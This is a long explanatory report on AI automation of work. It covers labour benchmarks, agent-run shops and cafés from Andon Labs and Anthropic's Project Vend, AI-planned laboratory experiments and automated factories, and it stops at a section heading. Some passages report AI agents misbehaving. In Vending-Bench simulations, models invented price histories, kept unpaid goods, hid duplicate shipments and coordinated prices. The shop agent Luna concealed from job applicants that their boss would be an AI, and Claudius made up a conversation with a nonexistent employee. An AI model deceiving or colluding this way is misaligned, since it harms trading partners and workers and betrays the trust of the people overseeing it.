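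FutureTech, a research group at MIT, studied much smaller units of work. The July 2026 version of *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) starts from the tasks listed in O\*NET, the American database of occupations. The researchers used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time. They then collected one or two written examples of each of 6,648 tasks and had five models, from a pool of 41, answer each example.

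People with experience of the job rated the answers from 1 to 9 based on how a hypothetical manager would see them, giving more than 60,000 ratings. A 7, or "minimally sufficient", means the answer meets the task's minimum requirements and the manager could use it without edits. An 8 means the answer is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better. Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8 and 27% scored 9.

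Mertens and colleagues wanted to know whether AI improves in "crashing waves", going quickly from failure to success on one set of tasks after another, or as a "rising tide" that lifts performance on nearly everything at once. They fitted a logistic curve, as METR does, and found that the chance $P$ of a usable answer depends only weakly on the number of minutes $T$ that the task takes a person:

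$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=1.02-0.27\log_{10}T$$

Models have a 63% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 57% chance on a ten-hour task. On METR's tasks, which are mostly software, success falls much more steeply with length. Newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks, which is consistent with a rising tide.

On tasks of an hour and a half, leading models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues also calculate that the length of task models can complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than most estimates from METR's tasks. The two figures describe the same improvement, because success rates fall so slowly as tasks get longer that a gain of about two percentage points doubles the length.

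### Why both results can be right

| | Remote Labor Index | MIT evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | A whole freelance project | One task from an occupation |
| Selection | Past projects that needed no contact with the client | Tasks on which GPT-4 expected a language model to save time |
| Length for a person | Median 11.5 hours | Mostly 1 to 10 hours |
| Output | Dozens of file types, including video, audio and 3D models | Text |
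| Standard | At least as good as a professional's work | Usable without edits |
| Planning left to the AI system | Which steps to take, with which tools, and how to make the files agree | How to produce one answer |

Length explains little of the gap. On the MIT curve, success falls by about six percentage points as task length rises from 1.5 to 11.5 hours. Length seems to matter even less on the Remote Labor Index, where the Center for AI Safety found that success stays flat or rises slightly as projects get longer. Agents can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they fail at jobs a professional can do quickly, such as transcribing music.

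The quality standard matters somewhat more, since requiring the quality of an average worker instead of minimal quality lowers the models' success rate in the MIT study by about ten percentage points. But even at the strictest rating, they succeeded 27% of the time, more than ten times as often as the best agent did on the Remote Labor Index at its launch.

Most of the gap therefore probably comes from the kind of work and the planning it requires. The few successes at launch support this, since they were mainly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for data visualisations, where an agent could often make one self-contained thing. By contrast, GPT-4 had selected the MIT tasks because language models seemed likely to help with them. The installation, maintenance and repair category, where 69% of answers were usable, did not include physical repairs such as fixing a boiler.

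The two studies don't show how much of the gap comes from unfamiliar file types and how much from planning. Testers could find out by giving agents the same bathroom project twice, once with the original brief and once with an architect's list of steps. If the list made little difference, the 3D software would be the main obstacle.

### GDPval and well-prepared instructions

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval falls between whole projects and single tasks, because it requires finished work products from 44 occupations and compares them with those of human experts. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May leading models scored above 70 on GDPval, close to the point where the benchmark stops distinguishing between them.

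The JobBench paper argues that GDPval's materials are too tidy. In one GDPval task for reporters, the agent edits a story from a packet of sources. The equivalent JobBench task gives the agent several years of water-quality data and federal guidance, and it has to find which readings exceed the limits and which communities are at risk before it can write anything. In the GDPval task, whoever assembled the packet had already done the corresponding work.

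The best agent scored 45.9% on JobBench. That isn't directly comparable with a GDPval score, because JobBench groups its criteria into chains and the AI judge gives credit for a chain only if the agent meets every criterion in it. Li and colleagues also designed JobBench around tasks that workers want to delegate, so it isn't a neutral sample of work. But the examples show how much of a job can be left out when someone prepares the materials.

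The Remote Labor Index has a milder version of the same problem. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI systems to become more useful as scores on the index and on GDPval rise. But they warn that the tasks in both are so well-defined and self-contained that even high scores wouldn't mean AI could do all the work of a digital profession.

Their employer, Epoch AI, has since tried models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, where the model has to gather the context itself. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the marking criteria on average. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The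 six included Fable 5.2, which led the Remote Labor Index that month.

This is one small organisation judging work it knows well, and its staff may mark strictly. Still, meeting two-thirds of the criteria doesn't reliably show that an employer would accept the work. A floor plan with only the door in the wrong place would score well on most checklists, but an employer could still reject it.

### When an agent could take a commission

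A client who wants a sound effect, a simple logo or an interactive chart can already write a brief, give it to an AI agent and have a fair chance of getting professional work. It is harder to say when a client could do this with any commission and expect it to succeed.

Welingelichte Kringen reports that the Center for AI Safety sees the index score doubling every three months and expects that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. That rate roughly fits the past year, but from 41.3% the score can double only once more. A more reasonable extrapolation uses the odds of success (successes divided by failures), which have no upper limit. If the odds keep growing at their average rate since launch, the best agent will pass 90% in about late summer 2027. Leaving out a single model, Fable 5.2, moves the date to the first half of 2028, which suggests the forecast is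 unreliable.

Mertens and colleagues' projection is slower, even though their tasks are easier. They estimate that by 2030 leading models will complete most of the text-based tasks in their data, with success rates of 88% to 97% at minimally sufficient quality and 85% to 96% at average-worker quality, depending on task length. The failure rate has been halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years. At that pace, a 30% failure rate in late 2025 becomes 6% to 8% by the end of 2030. Mertens and colleagues call their projection an upper bound, because limits on computing power or slower progress in algorithms could slow improvement.

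The odds of success rose about 27-fold in a year on the Remote Labor Index, but only about 40% a year in the MIT data. This may be partly because agents on the index began with problems that were easy to fix, such as corrupted files, small budgets and poor access to professional software. If so, progress there should slow once most of the remaining failures come from poor judgement. The MIT projection could also be too slow, since it extends a trend from five quarters that ended before any 2026 models came out. Repeating the MIT study with Fable 5.2 would be a good test, because the trend implies a success rate of only about 79% on 1.5-hour tasks at the end of 2026.

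Even if the MIT projection is right, it doesn't give a date for whole commissions. If a commission consisted of ten tasks of the kind MIT evaluated, and failures were independent, an agent that succeeded at each task 88% to 97% of the time would complete the commission only 28% to 74% of the time. Success rates on the Remote Labor Index are flat across project lengths, which suggests that real projects don't split up so neatly, and an agent that checks its work could do better. But the projection also assumes that someone has already divided the commission into tasks.

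Suppose the company that makes the air-quality monitor commissions a launch brochure. An agent might write copy, a table of specifications and a description for the illustrator that an experienced worker would each rate as usable. The brochure would still fail if the table came from an old version of the design, or if the company needed a brochure for landlords instead of homeowners. A freelancer would probably have asked about both before starting. Neither study tests whether an agent would ask, or what it would do if the client changed her mind halfway through.

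## Shops run by AI agents: Project Vend and its successors

Running a shop, unlike completing a freelance project, takes months of decisions that each affect the next. If this week's prices are too low, there is less money for next week's stock. Since 2025 Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, has put agents in charge of vending machines, a shop, a café and 15 online businesses. The agents did most of the planning and people did the physical work. Most of the businesses lost money.

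### A fridge in Anthropic's office

In Project Vend, Andon Labs and Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, named Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack. It could search the web, keep notes and send emails. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without telling Claudius, also acted as its wholesalers.

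Claudius quickly found suppliers of unusual products and refused to sell harmful ones, but it was bad at making money. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. When employees started ordering tungsten cubes, it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss. After one employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when nearly all its customers were staff, Claudius announced it would abolish discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

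Claudius also invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee and told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic doesn't know why this happened.

### New models, tools and colleagues

The second phase used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and few weeks ended in a loss. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. Its instructions also required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, which Anthropic considers one of the most effective changes. A second agent took over custom merchandise such as T-shirts, and this division of roles seems to have helped too.

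A third agent, the "CEO", was less useful. After it was added, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both of these gave up the full revenue from a sale. The CEO approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, much as Claude may miss bugs in code that Claude wrote.

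Over the same months, Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions, and employees grew tired of pestering Claudius for deals, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from better models. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the agents dealt with reporters who had not tired of this. According to Futurism, the newsroom's agents started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

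The project was also tiny. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven vending machines, with total sales of just over $14,000.

### A shop with employees

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique that sells books, candles, games and snacks. An agent called Luna, which initially ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, manages the shop. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Luna had much wider permissions than Claudius, which needed a person's approval for every purchase in Project Vend's second phase. Luna received these permissions months after Anthropic had concluded that its agents still needed a great deal of human support.

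Luna chose the goods, the interior and the logo. It advertised jobs, held about 20 interviews by video call with its camera off, and selected two employees. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) adds that Luna didn't tell applicants at the start of their interviews that their boss would be an AI, and failed to schedule anyone for opening day. Andon Labs' staff signed the lease and helped with permits, and the company formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay.

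Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. After five months, the $100,000 had shrunk to just over $60,000. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports revenue of about $20,000 and AI costs of about the same amount.

The true loss is probably larger than $40,000. If the budget fell by $40,000 while $20,000 came in, Luna spent about $60,000. Five months of rent and AI costs come to $57,500, which would leave $2,500 for stock, furniture and the wages of two employees, so Andon Labs must have paid some of the costs from other funds.

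Some of the loss was Luna's fault. It priced a $25 book at $48, and one employee said that many of the products come from Amazon, where customers could order them themselves. But the shop took in about $4,000 a month, so it couldn't have covered its rent even if the goods had cost nothing. A human manager might have lost money there too, and nobody has run a similar shop under a human manager for comparison. When a reporter visited in September, there were no other customers, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Andon Labs still listed the shop among its projects in December, though that doesn't show how much it was selling.

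### How often people stepped in

Andon Labs' staff intervened several times because Luna had overlooked employment law, etailment reports. A monitoring system compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts staff when Luna breaks a rule. Co-founder Axel Backlund told the *San Francisco Standard* that people always oversee high-stakes decisions, according to World Journal's *AI當老闆也會炒人 全美首店開業4個月卻虧4萬元*. These accounts don't include a count of interventions, which would be the most useful figure for judging how independently Luna works.

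The agent Luna describes its work in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post it wrote in reply to sceptics. According to the post, Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and consults "the Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. That is plausible for orders and shift schedules, but the post is also advertising.

The first dismissal shows why it matters whether the AI or a human starts a decision. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that an employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy and then forgotten it. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), Andon Labs then prompted Luna to search its memory for policies and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended "parting ways", and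 staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Without the prompt, the worker would probably have kept the job for longer, although headlines credited Luna with the firing. The prompt also hinted at the answer. In this case, the people who decided when to ask Luna and what to ask about held much of the real authority.

### A café and fifteen online businesses

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in the same month as the shop. An agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, hires the staff and orders supplies, while baristas make the coffee. By early May the café had sold more than $5,700 worth of food and drink but had less than $5,000 of its budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026).

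Andon Labs removed the human workers from its newest test. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses on 30 November, with $1,000 per business and no human help. The agents chose what to sell and had bank accounts, debit cards and web hosting.

All 15 businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lost money. Together they made 12 sales and lost $2,742. Fable's businesses made 11 of the sales and lost an average of $203 each, while Gemini's made one sale and lost an average of $256 each. Astra's sold nothing but lost an average of only $89 each, and Astra ranked first because the ranking rewards low spending.

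The test is weak evidence about how these agents would manage an established company, because few people could make a new business profitable in 77 hours and the rules banned unsolicited sales messages. It does suggest that the agents can set up a business much faster than they can find customers for it.

### Planning before manual work

Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' other founder, says these operations have no human "decision-makers", according to Fortune (2026). People still do the physical tasks. A small shop can easily automate management before routine manual work, although many discussions of automation assume the opposite order. Ordering stock, setting prices and scheduling shifts require only software and a payment card, while unpacking ceramics and arranging them on a shelf requires a capable robot.

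Luna's management is at roughly AL4 on the automation scale. People set the goal, supervise, and authorise the highest-stakes decisions, while the agent works out most of the steps. The maker of the air-quality monitor could do the same by having an agent plan production and instruct the thirty people who solder the boards.

Human workers also correct bad plans, which makes the planner look better than it is. Willison (2026) relays in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested a high-speed oven. A machine that simply followed instructions might have put the eggs in, but the baristas explained that they would probably explode.

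An AI manager isn't necessarily cheap, either. Luna's AI costs were about $4,000 a month, which might be less than a full-time manager's salary but was as much as the shop took in. Andon Labs is opening its platform to other businesses, so more people may soon work for such agents even if the agents don't yet make money.

### Why simulated shops make more money

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which an agent starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a year. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), from September, gives these average final balances:

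| Model | Final balance | Multiple of the starting $500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 |

Even the weakest of these models multiplied its money 18-fold, while Luna lost nearly 40% of its budget in five months. The largest differences between the simulation and the real shop are probably rent and demand. The simulated machine costs $2 a day to operate, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, while Andon Market's rent is about $250 a day. Simulated demand depends on price, weather, season and weekday, so an agent that stocks sensible products at sensible prices will sell them. Luna had to persuade people to enter an unfamiliar shop and buy something.

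Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes some difficulties in the simulation, including dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. But agents can also profit from behaviour that would cost a real business money. In the September runs, Opus 5.5 invented price histories when it bargained with suppliers, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the agents coordinated their prices in an earlier contest between three models. Real suppliers can sue or stop delivering, and price-fixing is illegal. Andon Labs could measure how much of the profit depends on such conduct by rerunning the simulation with it forbidden.

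### Knowledge, memory and persuasion

The agents' mistakes from lack of knowledge have fallen most where someone could give them the missing fact. Claudius rarely sold at a loss once it could see what it had paid. It did worse when it had to recognise for itself that it needed to look something up. In the second phase, Claudius and its CEO were ready to agree in advance on a price for onions in January until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. The models had probably encountered both laws in training but didn't apply them. Luna's trouble with employment law suggests that this weakness has persisted through several generations of models.

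Memory has improved too, at least in simulation. In the original Vending-Bench, every model had some runs in which it lost track of orders or misread delivery schedules and rarely recovered. Steel.dev notes that these failures weren't linked to how full the model's context window was (the amount of text it can process at once). The agents could keep unlimited notes but didn't use them well. Current models could hardly average more than $10,000 if many of their runs still failed that way. In the real shop, though, Luna consulted its saved attendance policy only when somebody told it to.

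There is little evidence that the agents have become harder to persuade. Claudius gave fewer discounts in the second phase, but it also believed an employee's unsupported claim about a staff vote and announced that another employee had been elected CEO. No later test has been as hostile as the one in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom. Luna seems just as eager to please, and let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning. In July, when Luna was running on the much newer Claude Fable 5, it recorded "no issue" after an employee who had promised to be half an hour late opened the shop 91 minutes late.

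Anthropic suspects that this softness comes from training models to be helpful. Stricter instructions might reduce it, but an agent told to put profit first may commit more fraud as well as give fewer discounts. Petersson says that more ruthless models made more money in Andon Labs' tests, and models from the same family as Luna's lied to suppliers in the simulation to increase their profits.

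## Laboratories in which AI plans the experiments

At Andon Market, an AI agent orders the goods and people put them on the shelves. In a self-driving laboratory, machines also do part of the physical work by moving samples, mixing chemicals and taking measurements. In the best-documented recent case, people set up the procedure, OpenAI's GPT-5 designed about 36,000 chemical mixtures, and robots tested them.

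### Propose, check, run, measure, update

AI software proposes an experiment, a program checks that the equipment can carry it out, robots run it and instruments measure the result. The software then updates its estimates and proposes the next experiment. The check matters because, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out, a wrong command can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a safety hazard.

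*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) expresses the first step as choosing the experiment $a$ with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}[U(a)]+\eta I(a)-\lambda\,\mathrm{Cost}(a)-\kappa\,\mathrm{Risk}(a)$$

Here $U$ is how useful the result would be, $I$ is how much information the experiment is expected to provide, and the other letters are weights. Without the $I$ term, the software would tend to keep testing small variations on its best recipe and never try unfamiliar ones. A language model doesn't need to compute this formula to choose experiments. GPT-5 wrote its reasons for each batch in a laboratory notebook.

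People usually decide what counts as a useful result. *Physical AI* (2026) describes laboratories in which the objective, the workflow, the instruments and the basic way of interpreting measurements are set before the first experiment. The software then searches within those limits, while people supply materials and repair the machines.

### GPT-5 and the protein recipes

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without living cells. DNA for the protein goes into a mixture of salts, sugars, chemical building blocks and lysate, the machinery from broken-open bacteria. The ingredients interact, so a cheap mixture is hard to find by intuition.

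In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5 to the robots of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, to make a green fluorescent protein as cheaply as possible. GPT-5 planned the contents of plastic plates with 384 small wells. Each plate held 78 mixtures in four copies, plus controls. The robots filled the plates, usually left them for 20 hours and then measured how brightly the mixtures glowed.

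Six rounds used 480 plates and 29,527 different mixtures. The better-known total of 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates covers the whole six-month project and presumably includes tests outside those rounds. The cheapest recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the lowest published cost of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

| Step | GPT-5 and the machines | People |
|---|---|---|
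| Objective | Nothing | Chose the problem and the measure of success |
| Propose | Chose ingredients and amounts, suggested new ones | Set the plate layout, bought the new ingredients |
| Check | Rejected designs the robots couldn't carry out | Wrote the checking program and corrected it |
| Run | Mixed and incubated the reactions | Wrote the robots' protocols, prepared and loaded materials |
| Measure | Recorded the glow | Fixed inaccurate dispensing, retested the best mixtures by hand |
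| Update | Interpreted the results | Improved the DNA and lysate, supplied a rival's paper |

### Where the 40% came from

The extra protein alone would have lowered the cost from $698 to about $550 a gram. The rest of the saving came from a cheaper mixture, at about $1,280 a litre instead of $1,676. Roughly four-fifths of that reduction came from using less lysate and DNA, which made up over 90% of the old recipe's cost. GPT-5 probably didn't choose those amounts, because the standard procedure put the same quantity of each into every well. (It still had to find a mixture that worked with less of them.)

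The higher yield is also hard to credit to GPT-5 alone. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, reports that the biggest jump came in the fourth round. By then the team had given GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the $698 record. Ginkgo's staff had also improved the DNA and the lysate. Michael Jewett, whose laboratory set that record, called the new recipe "broadly similar" to his own and said it was difficult to know how much his work had helped.

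Before GPT-5 had seen Jewett's paper, it suggested replacing some expensive building blocks with cheaper related compounds, the same substitution that was central to his result.

The headline cost comparison between the two recipes is weaker than it appears. Smith and colleagues took the $698 from Jewett's paper and did not make his recipe alongside theirs. Their own $422 comes from small tubes that staff filled by hand, where the reactions get more oxygen than in the robots' plates. In those plates, the same recipe yielded about a tenth as much protein per litre. Running both recipes in the same tubes, with the same lysate and DNA, would show how much of the cost difference comes from the new recipe.

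No outside laboratory appears to have reproduced the gain, and every author has worked for OpenAI or Ginkgo. The recipe is for sale, so others could test it. It may not work well for other proteins. When the team tried one of its best recipes on twelve other proteins, it could detect nine, and only six reached the amount needed to show up in a standard laboratory test. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers one protein in one system.

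### Errors and human labour

Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws that the team discovered after running them. In one, GPT-5 included so many ingredients that the volume of water came out negative, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. Technicians ran the plate anyway with slightly more liquid than planned. In the other, a unit conversion error left every well with only two sugars in it.

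That is a good record, but it counts only designs that had passed the automatic check. The team asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as it needed because some would fail. The sugar plate also shows the limit of such a check, since the robots could carry out the experiment even though it was pointless. In some rounds, a second AI model acting as a senior scientist scored the designs, but its scores did not clearly distinguish the better ones.

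Smith and colleagues write that people mostly prepared, loaded and unloaded materials. Their list of contributions credits eight people with this work, eight with making lysate, five with preparing stock solutions and six with monitoring the laboratory remotely, and some people appear in more than one group. The paper doesn't give the hours worked, so it is unclear how much labour the robots saved.

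Staff also had to make the measurements reliable. In the first round, copies of the same mixture often gave results that varied by more than 40%, a problem GPT-5 flagged in its notes. Staff tested the liquids by hand and changed several, which reduced the typical variation to 17%.

### A-Lab and the meaning of "new"

The protein was a convenient target because it glows when the experiment works. Results were harder to measure at A-Lab, in Berkeley, California. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) presents A-Lab as a way to make inorganic powders that computers had predicted but chemists had not yet made. Software chose a recipe, robots mixed and heated the ingredients, and other software analysed the product. The abstract, which QxMD reproduces, claims that the lab made 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17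 days.

A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction, in which X-rays scatter off a crystal in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged. Similar crystals can give very similar patterns, and a powder may contain several kinds of crystal. Outside chemists objected that the patterns didn't establish what A-Lab had made, and that some of the materials weren't new.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues replied in 2026 with *Author Correction*, which says they had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. Scientific papers don't usually use "novel" that way, and the title now says "inorganic materials" instead. The team also removed a compound that had been included in the software's training data by mistake. They re-examined the other 40 patterns by hand, confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive.

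So the claim of novelty was wrong, but most of the identifications were confirmed. The team checked its own work, although independent reviewers examined the new analysis. The re-examination covered only reported successes, so it can't reveal any target that A-Lab made but failed to identify.

A wrong identification does more damage in an automated loop than in a single experiment, because the software uses it to decide what to do next. Suppose half of all attempts make the intended material, and the software correctly identifies all of these but also classifies a fifth of the failures as successes. In 100 attempts, it reports 60 successes, 10 of them false. It then stops work on those 10 targets and may learn from their faulty recipes. With ten times as many robots, it would report 100 false successes in the same period.

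If the instrument can't distinguish the two materials, repeating the same measurement wouldn't help, but a different kind of measurement might. Similarly, a coding agent may keep missing a bug it can't recognise. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* recommends audits, novelty checks and independent replication, all of which reduce the time saved by using robots.

### Newer laboratories

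The broadest demonstration of 2026 is AutoDNA, which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in *Nature* in November. A person types a request, and AI agents design the experiment and run it on more than 20 types of equipment. According to *ИИ полностью заменил биологов в лаборатории* (2026), people only refill supplies and service the machines, while the agents adjust settings and handle malfunctions.

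Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026) reports four tests of AutoDNA. The lab matched the yields of an expert-optimised method for making DNA and ran concurrent procedures 3.2 times faster. It stored digital data in DNA and recovered it exactly, and it identified a cancer mutation that a clinic had already detected.

AutoDNA comes much closer to machine-planned work than the protein project, because its agents choose the steps as well as the ingredients. But the tests used data and a mutation for which the answers were already known, which made success easy to verify. They are good evidence that AutoDNA can carry out established molecular biology, but much weaker evidence that it could run a research programme on an unsolved question.

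Other laboratories also report large gains in speed, though they measure them differently. *The convergent laboratory* (2026), a review, describes one that tests 30 catalysts in two hours and found a record-performing catalyst in five weeks. Conventional methods would have taken an estimated 60 weeks, but nobody ran them for comparison. The review credits the result to combining automation with human expertise.

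Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. The drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, mostly by photographing cells in tiny wells. These figures measure very different things, and an "experiment" at Recursion may be one well on a plate. Neither figure shows how often humans intervene per experiment, which would be a better guide to how soon labs could run without them.

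### What limits the pace

GPT-5 took about an hour to analyse a round and plan the next, while the reactions usually took 20 hours. In a cycle made up of only those two stages, instant planning would save less than 5% of the time. Some tests are much slower, such as checking whether a sensor coating on the air-quality monitor survives a winter, which could take the whole season unless a trusted, faster test were available.

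But chemistry wasn't the main constraint in the protein project either. The six rounds took six months, or about a month each, while the reactions in any one plate took a day. Preparing materials, waiting for machines and fixing the process presumably took much of the rest. The last three rounds took two months in total, so better organisation and more equipment could probably speed up this kind of work a great deal before reaction time became the limit.

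Reliability is harder to achieve. An AutoDNA project can involve thousands of operations. If each operation worked 99.9% of the time and failures could not be recovered from, a project of 2,000 operations would succeed only about 14% of the time. Recovering from a failure sometimes still takes a person. When a rack jams or a sample spills at A-Lab, work stops and a graduate student gets an alert. She can check the cameras and try to fix the problem from bed, according to Scientific American.

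Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Building Labs* that existing laboratories can run only the procedures they were built for, and that adapting them requires extensive manual engineering. They propose a system that, given a scientific goal, designs the layout, teaches the robots new skills and assembles the workflow. If it works reliably outside their own laboratory, it would remove much of the set-up work that people still do. According to researchers cited in Briefly's *Daily briefing*, robots also struggle with tasks that need dexterity, and the approach may not suit experiments without a clear measure of progress.

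New hardware is expensive, but the price varies with the job. The Innovative Genomics Institute in California studies cattle microbes with a $1 million set-up, one automation engineer and one microbiologist. A Ginkgo system at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory cost $47 million. Researchers can avoid the initial expense by renting. Ginkgo has sold remote access to its own laboratory since March 2026, from $39 a run. Remote access should spread the technology faster than if every university had to buy robots, at least for experiments that Ginkgo's existing instruments can run.

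Even a company that can pay for more laboratory capacity can't add it as quickly as computing for coding agents, because somebody has to build, install and maintain each machine. The US Department of Energy is funding a 97-robot laboratory at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Scientific American reports that it is due to start operating by 2030.

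## Factories: unstaffed plants and humanoid robots

A factory is much easier to run without people than a self-driving laboratory because it repeats the same steps thousands of times, while the laboratory's robots do something different with every batch. People usually still plan the factory's steps.

### Factories with the lights off

The best-known lights-out factory belongs to FANUC, a Japanese company whose robots have assembled other robots since 2001. A FANUC executive said in 2003 that the plant made about 50 robots every 24 hours and could run unsupervised for as long as 30 days. The claim is plausible because the robots are a standard product made mostly of rigid parts. But the 30-day maximum comes from a company that sells factory automation, and no outsider seems to have audited a run that long.

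Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, opened a phone factory in Beijing in 2024 and said it could make 10 million phones a year, or about one every three seconds, by working round the clock. According to Xiaomi, machines carry out all of the "key processes", so people may still do some of the others, and technicians still have to maintain the equipment. Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, also said the factory's software could find problems and improve the production process. If that's true, machines have taken over a little of the planning, but he didn't say how many changes the software had made or whether engineers approved them.

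*The AI industrial explosion part 5*, an essay on what it would take to automate industrial labour, explains why so few plants work this way. An ordinary robot arm can't sense its surroundings well enough to adapt, so engineers must plan every motion in advance. Planning and installation cost several times as much as the arm, so using one pays off only when a factory makes large numbers of nearly identical items.

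If the maker of the air-quality monitor runs a lights-out line and switches to a taller sensor, an engineer has to redesign the gripper, move the inspection camera, check that the case still closes and rewrite the robots' programs before the line can run unstaffed again. A machine-planned factory would work out those changes itself from the new drawing. Neither FANUC nor Xiaomi has shown that.

### Five million robots

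Factories had about 5 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026). They installed more than 600,000 robots that year, but the total grew by only about 410,000, so nearly a third of the new robots replaced old ones.

Robot installations were roughly flat from 2022 to 2024. The International Federation of Robotics' *World Robotics 2025 report* (2025) counted 542,000 in 2024, 74% of them in Asia. The total was 2% below the 2022 record. US factories installed 38,000 robots in 2025, more than a third of them in the car industry, according to preliminary figures in the federation's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026).

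The world average is now 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. South Korea has 1,066, or more than one for every ten employees. Korean factories still employ many people, so even a sevenfold increase in the world's robot density wouldn't by itself leave factories unstaffed.

### Why Tesla took robots out

In early 2018 Tesla was trying to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week on an unusually automated line but was making about 2,000. In April Elon Musk, its chief executive, said the excessive automation was his mistake. He said Tesla had scrapped a complicated network of conveyor belts because it didn't work. In June Tesla added an assembly line in a large tent, with simpler equipment and more manual work, and the company reached 5,000 cars in the last week of that month.

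One of the failures involved a robot that was supposed to place fibreglass mats on top of battery packs. It was bad at picking them up, as robots often are with soft materials. Tesla then tested cars with and without the mats and found that the cars didn't need them. A better gripper would have let the robot pick up the mats, but Tesla would still have been automating an unnecessary step, so at least part of the problem was the plan.

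Robots have improved at handling soft things since then. In 2025 Benjie Holson, a former Google roboticist, published a set of household tasks that he thought no current system could do. Within months, Physical Intelligence demonstrated most of them using cameras and simple grippers. Holson has since published a harder list that nobody has completed. *The AI industrial explosion part 5* names wiring as the main exception in factories. Machines can cut, strip and splice cables, but none can route a whole wire harness, the bundle of cables that runs through a car.

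### Figure's robots at BMW

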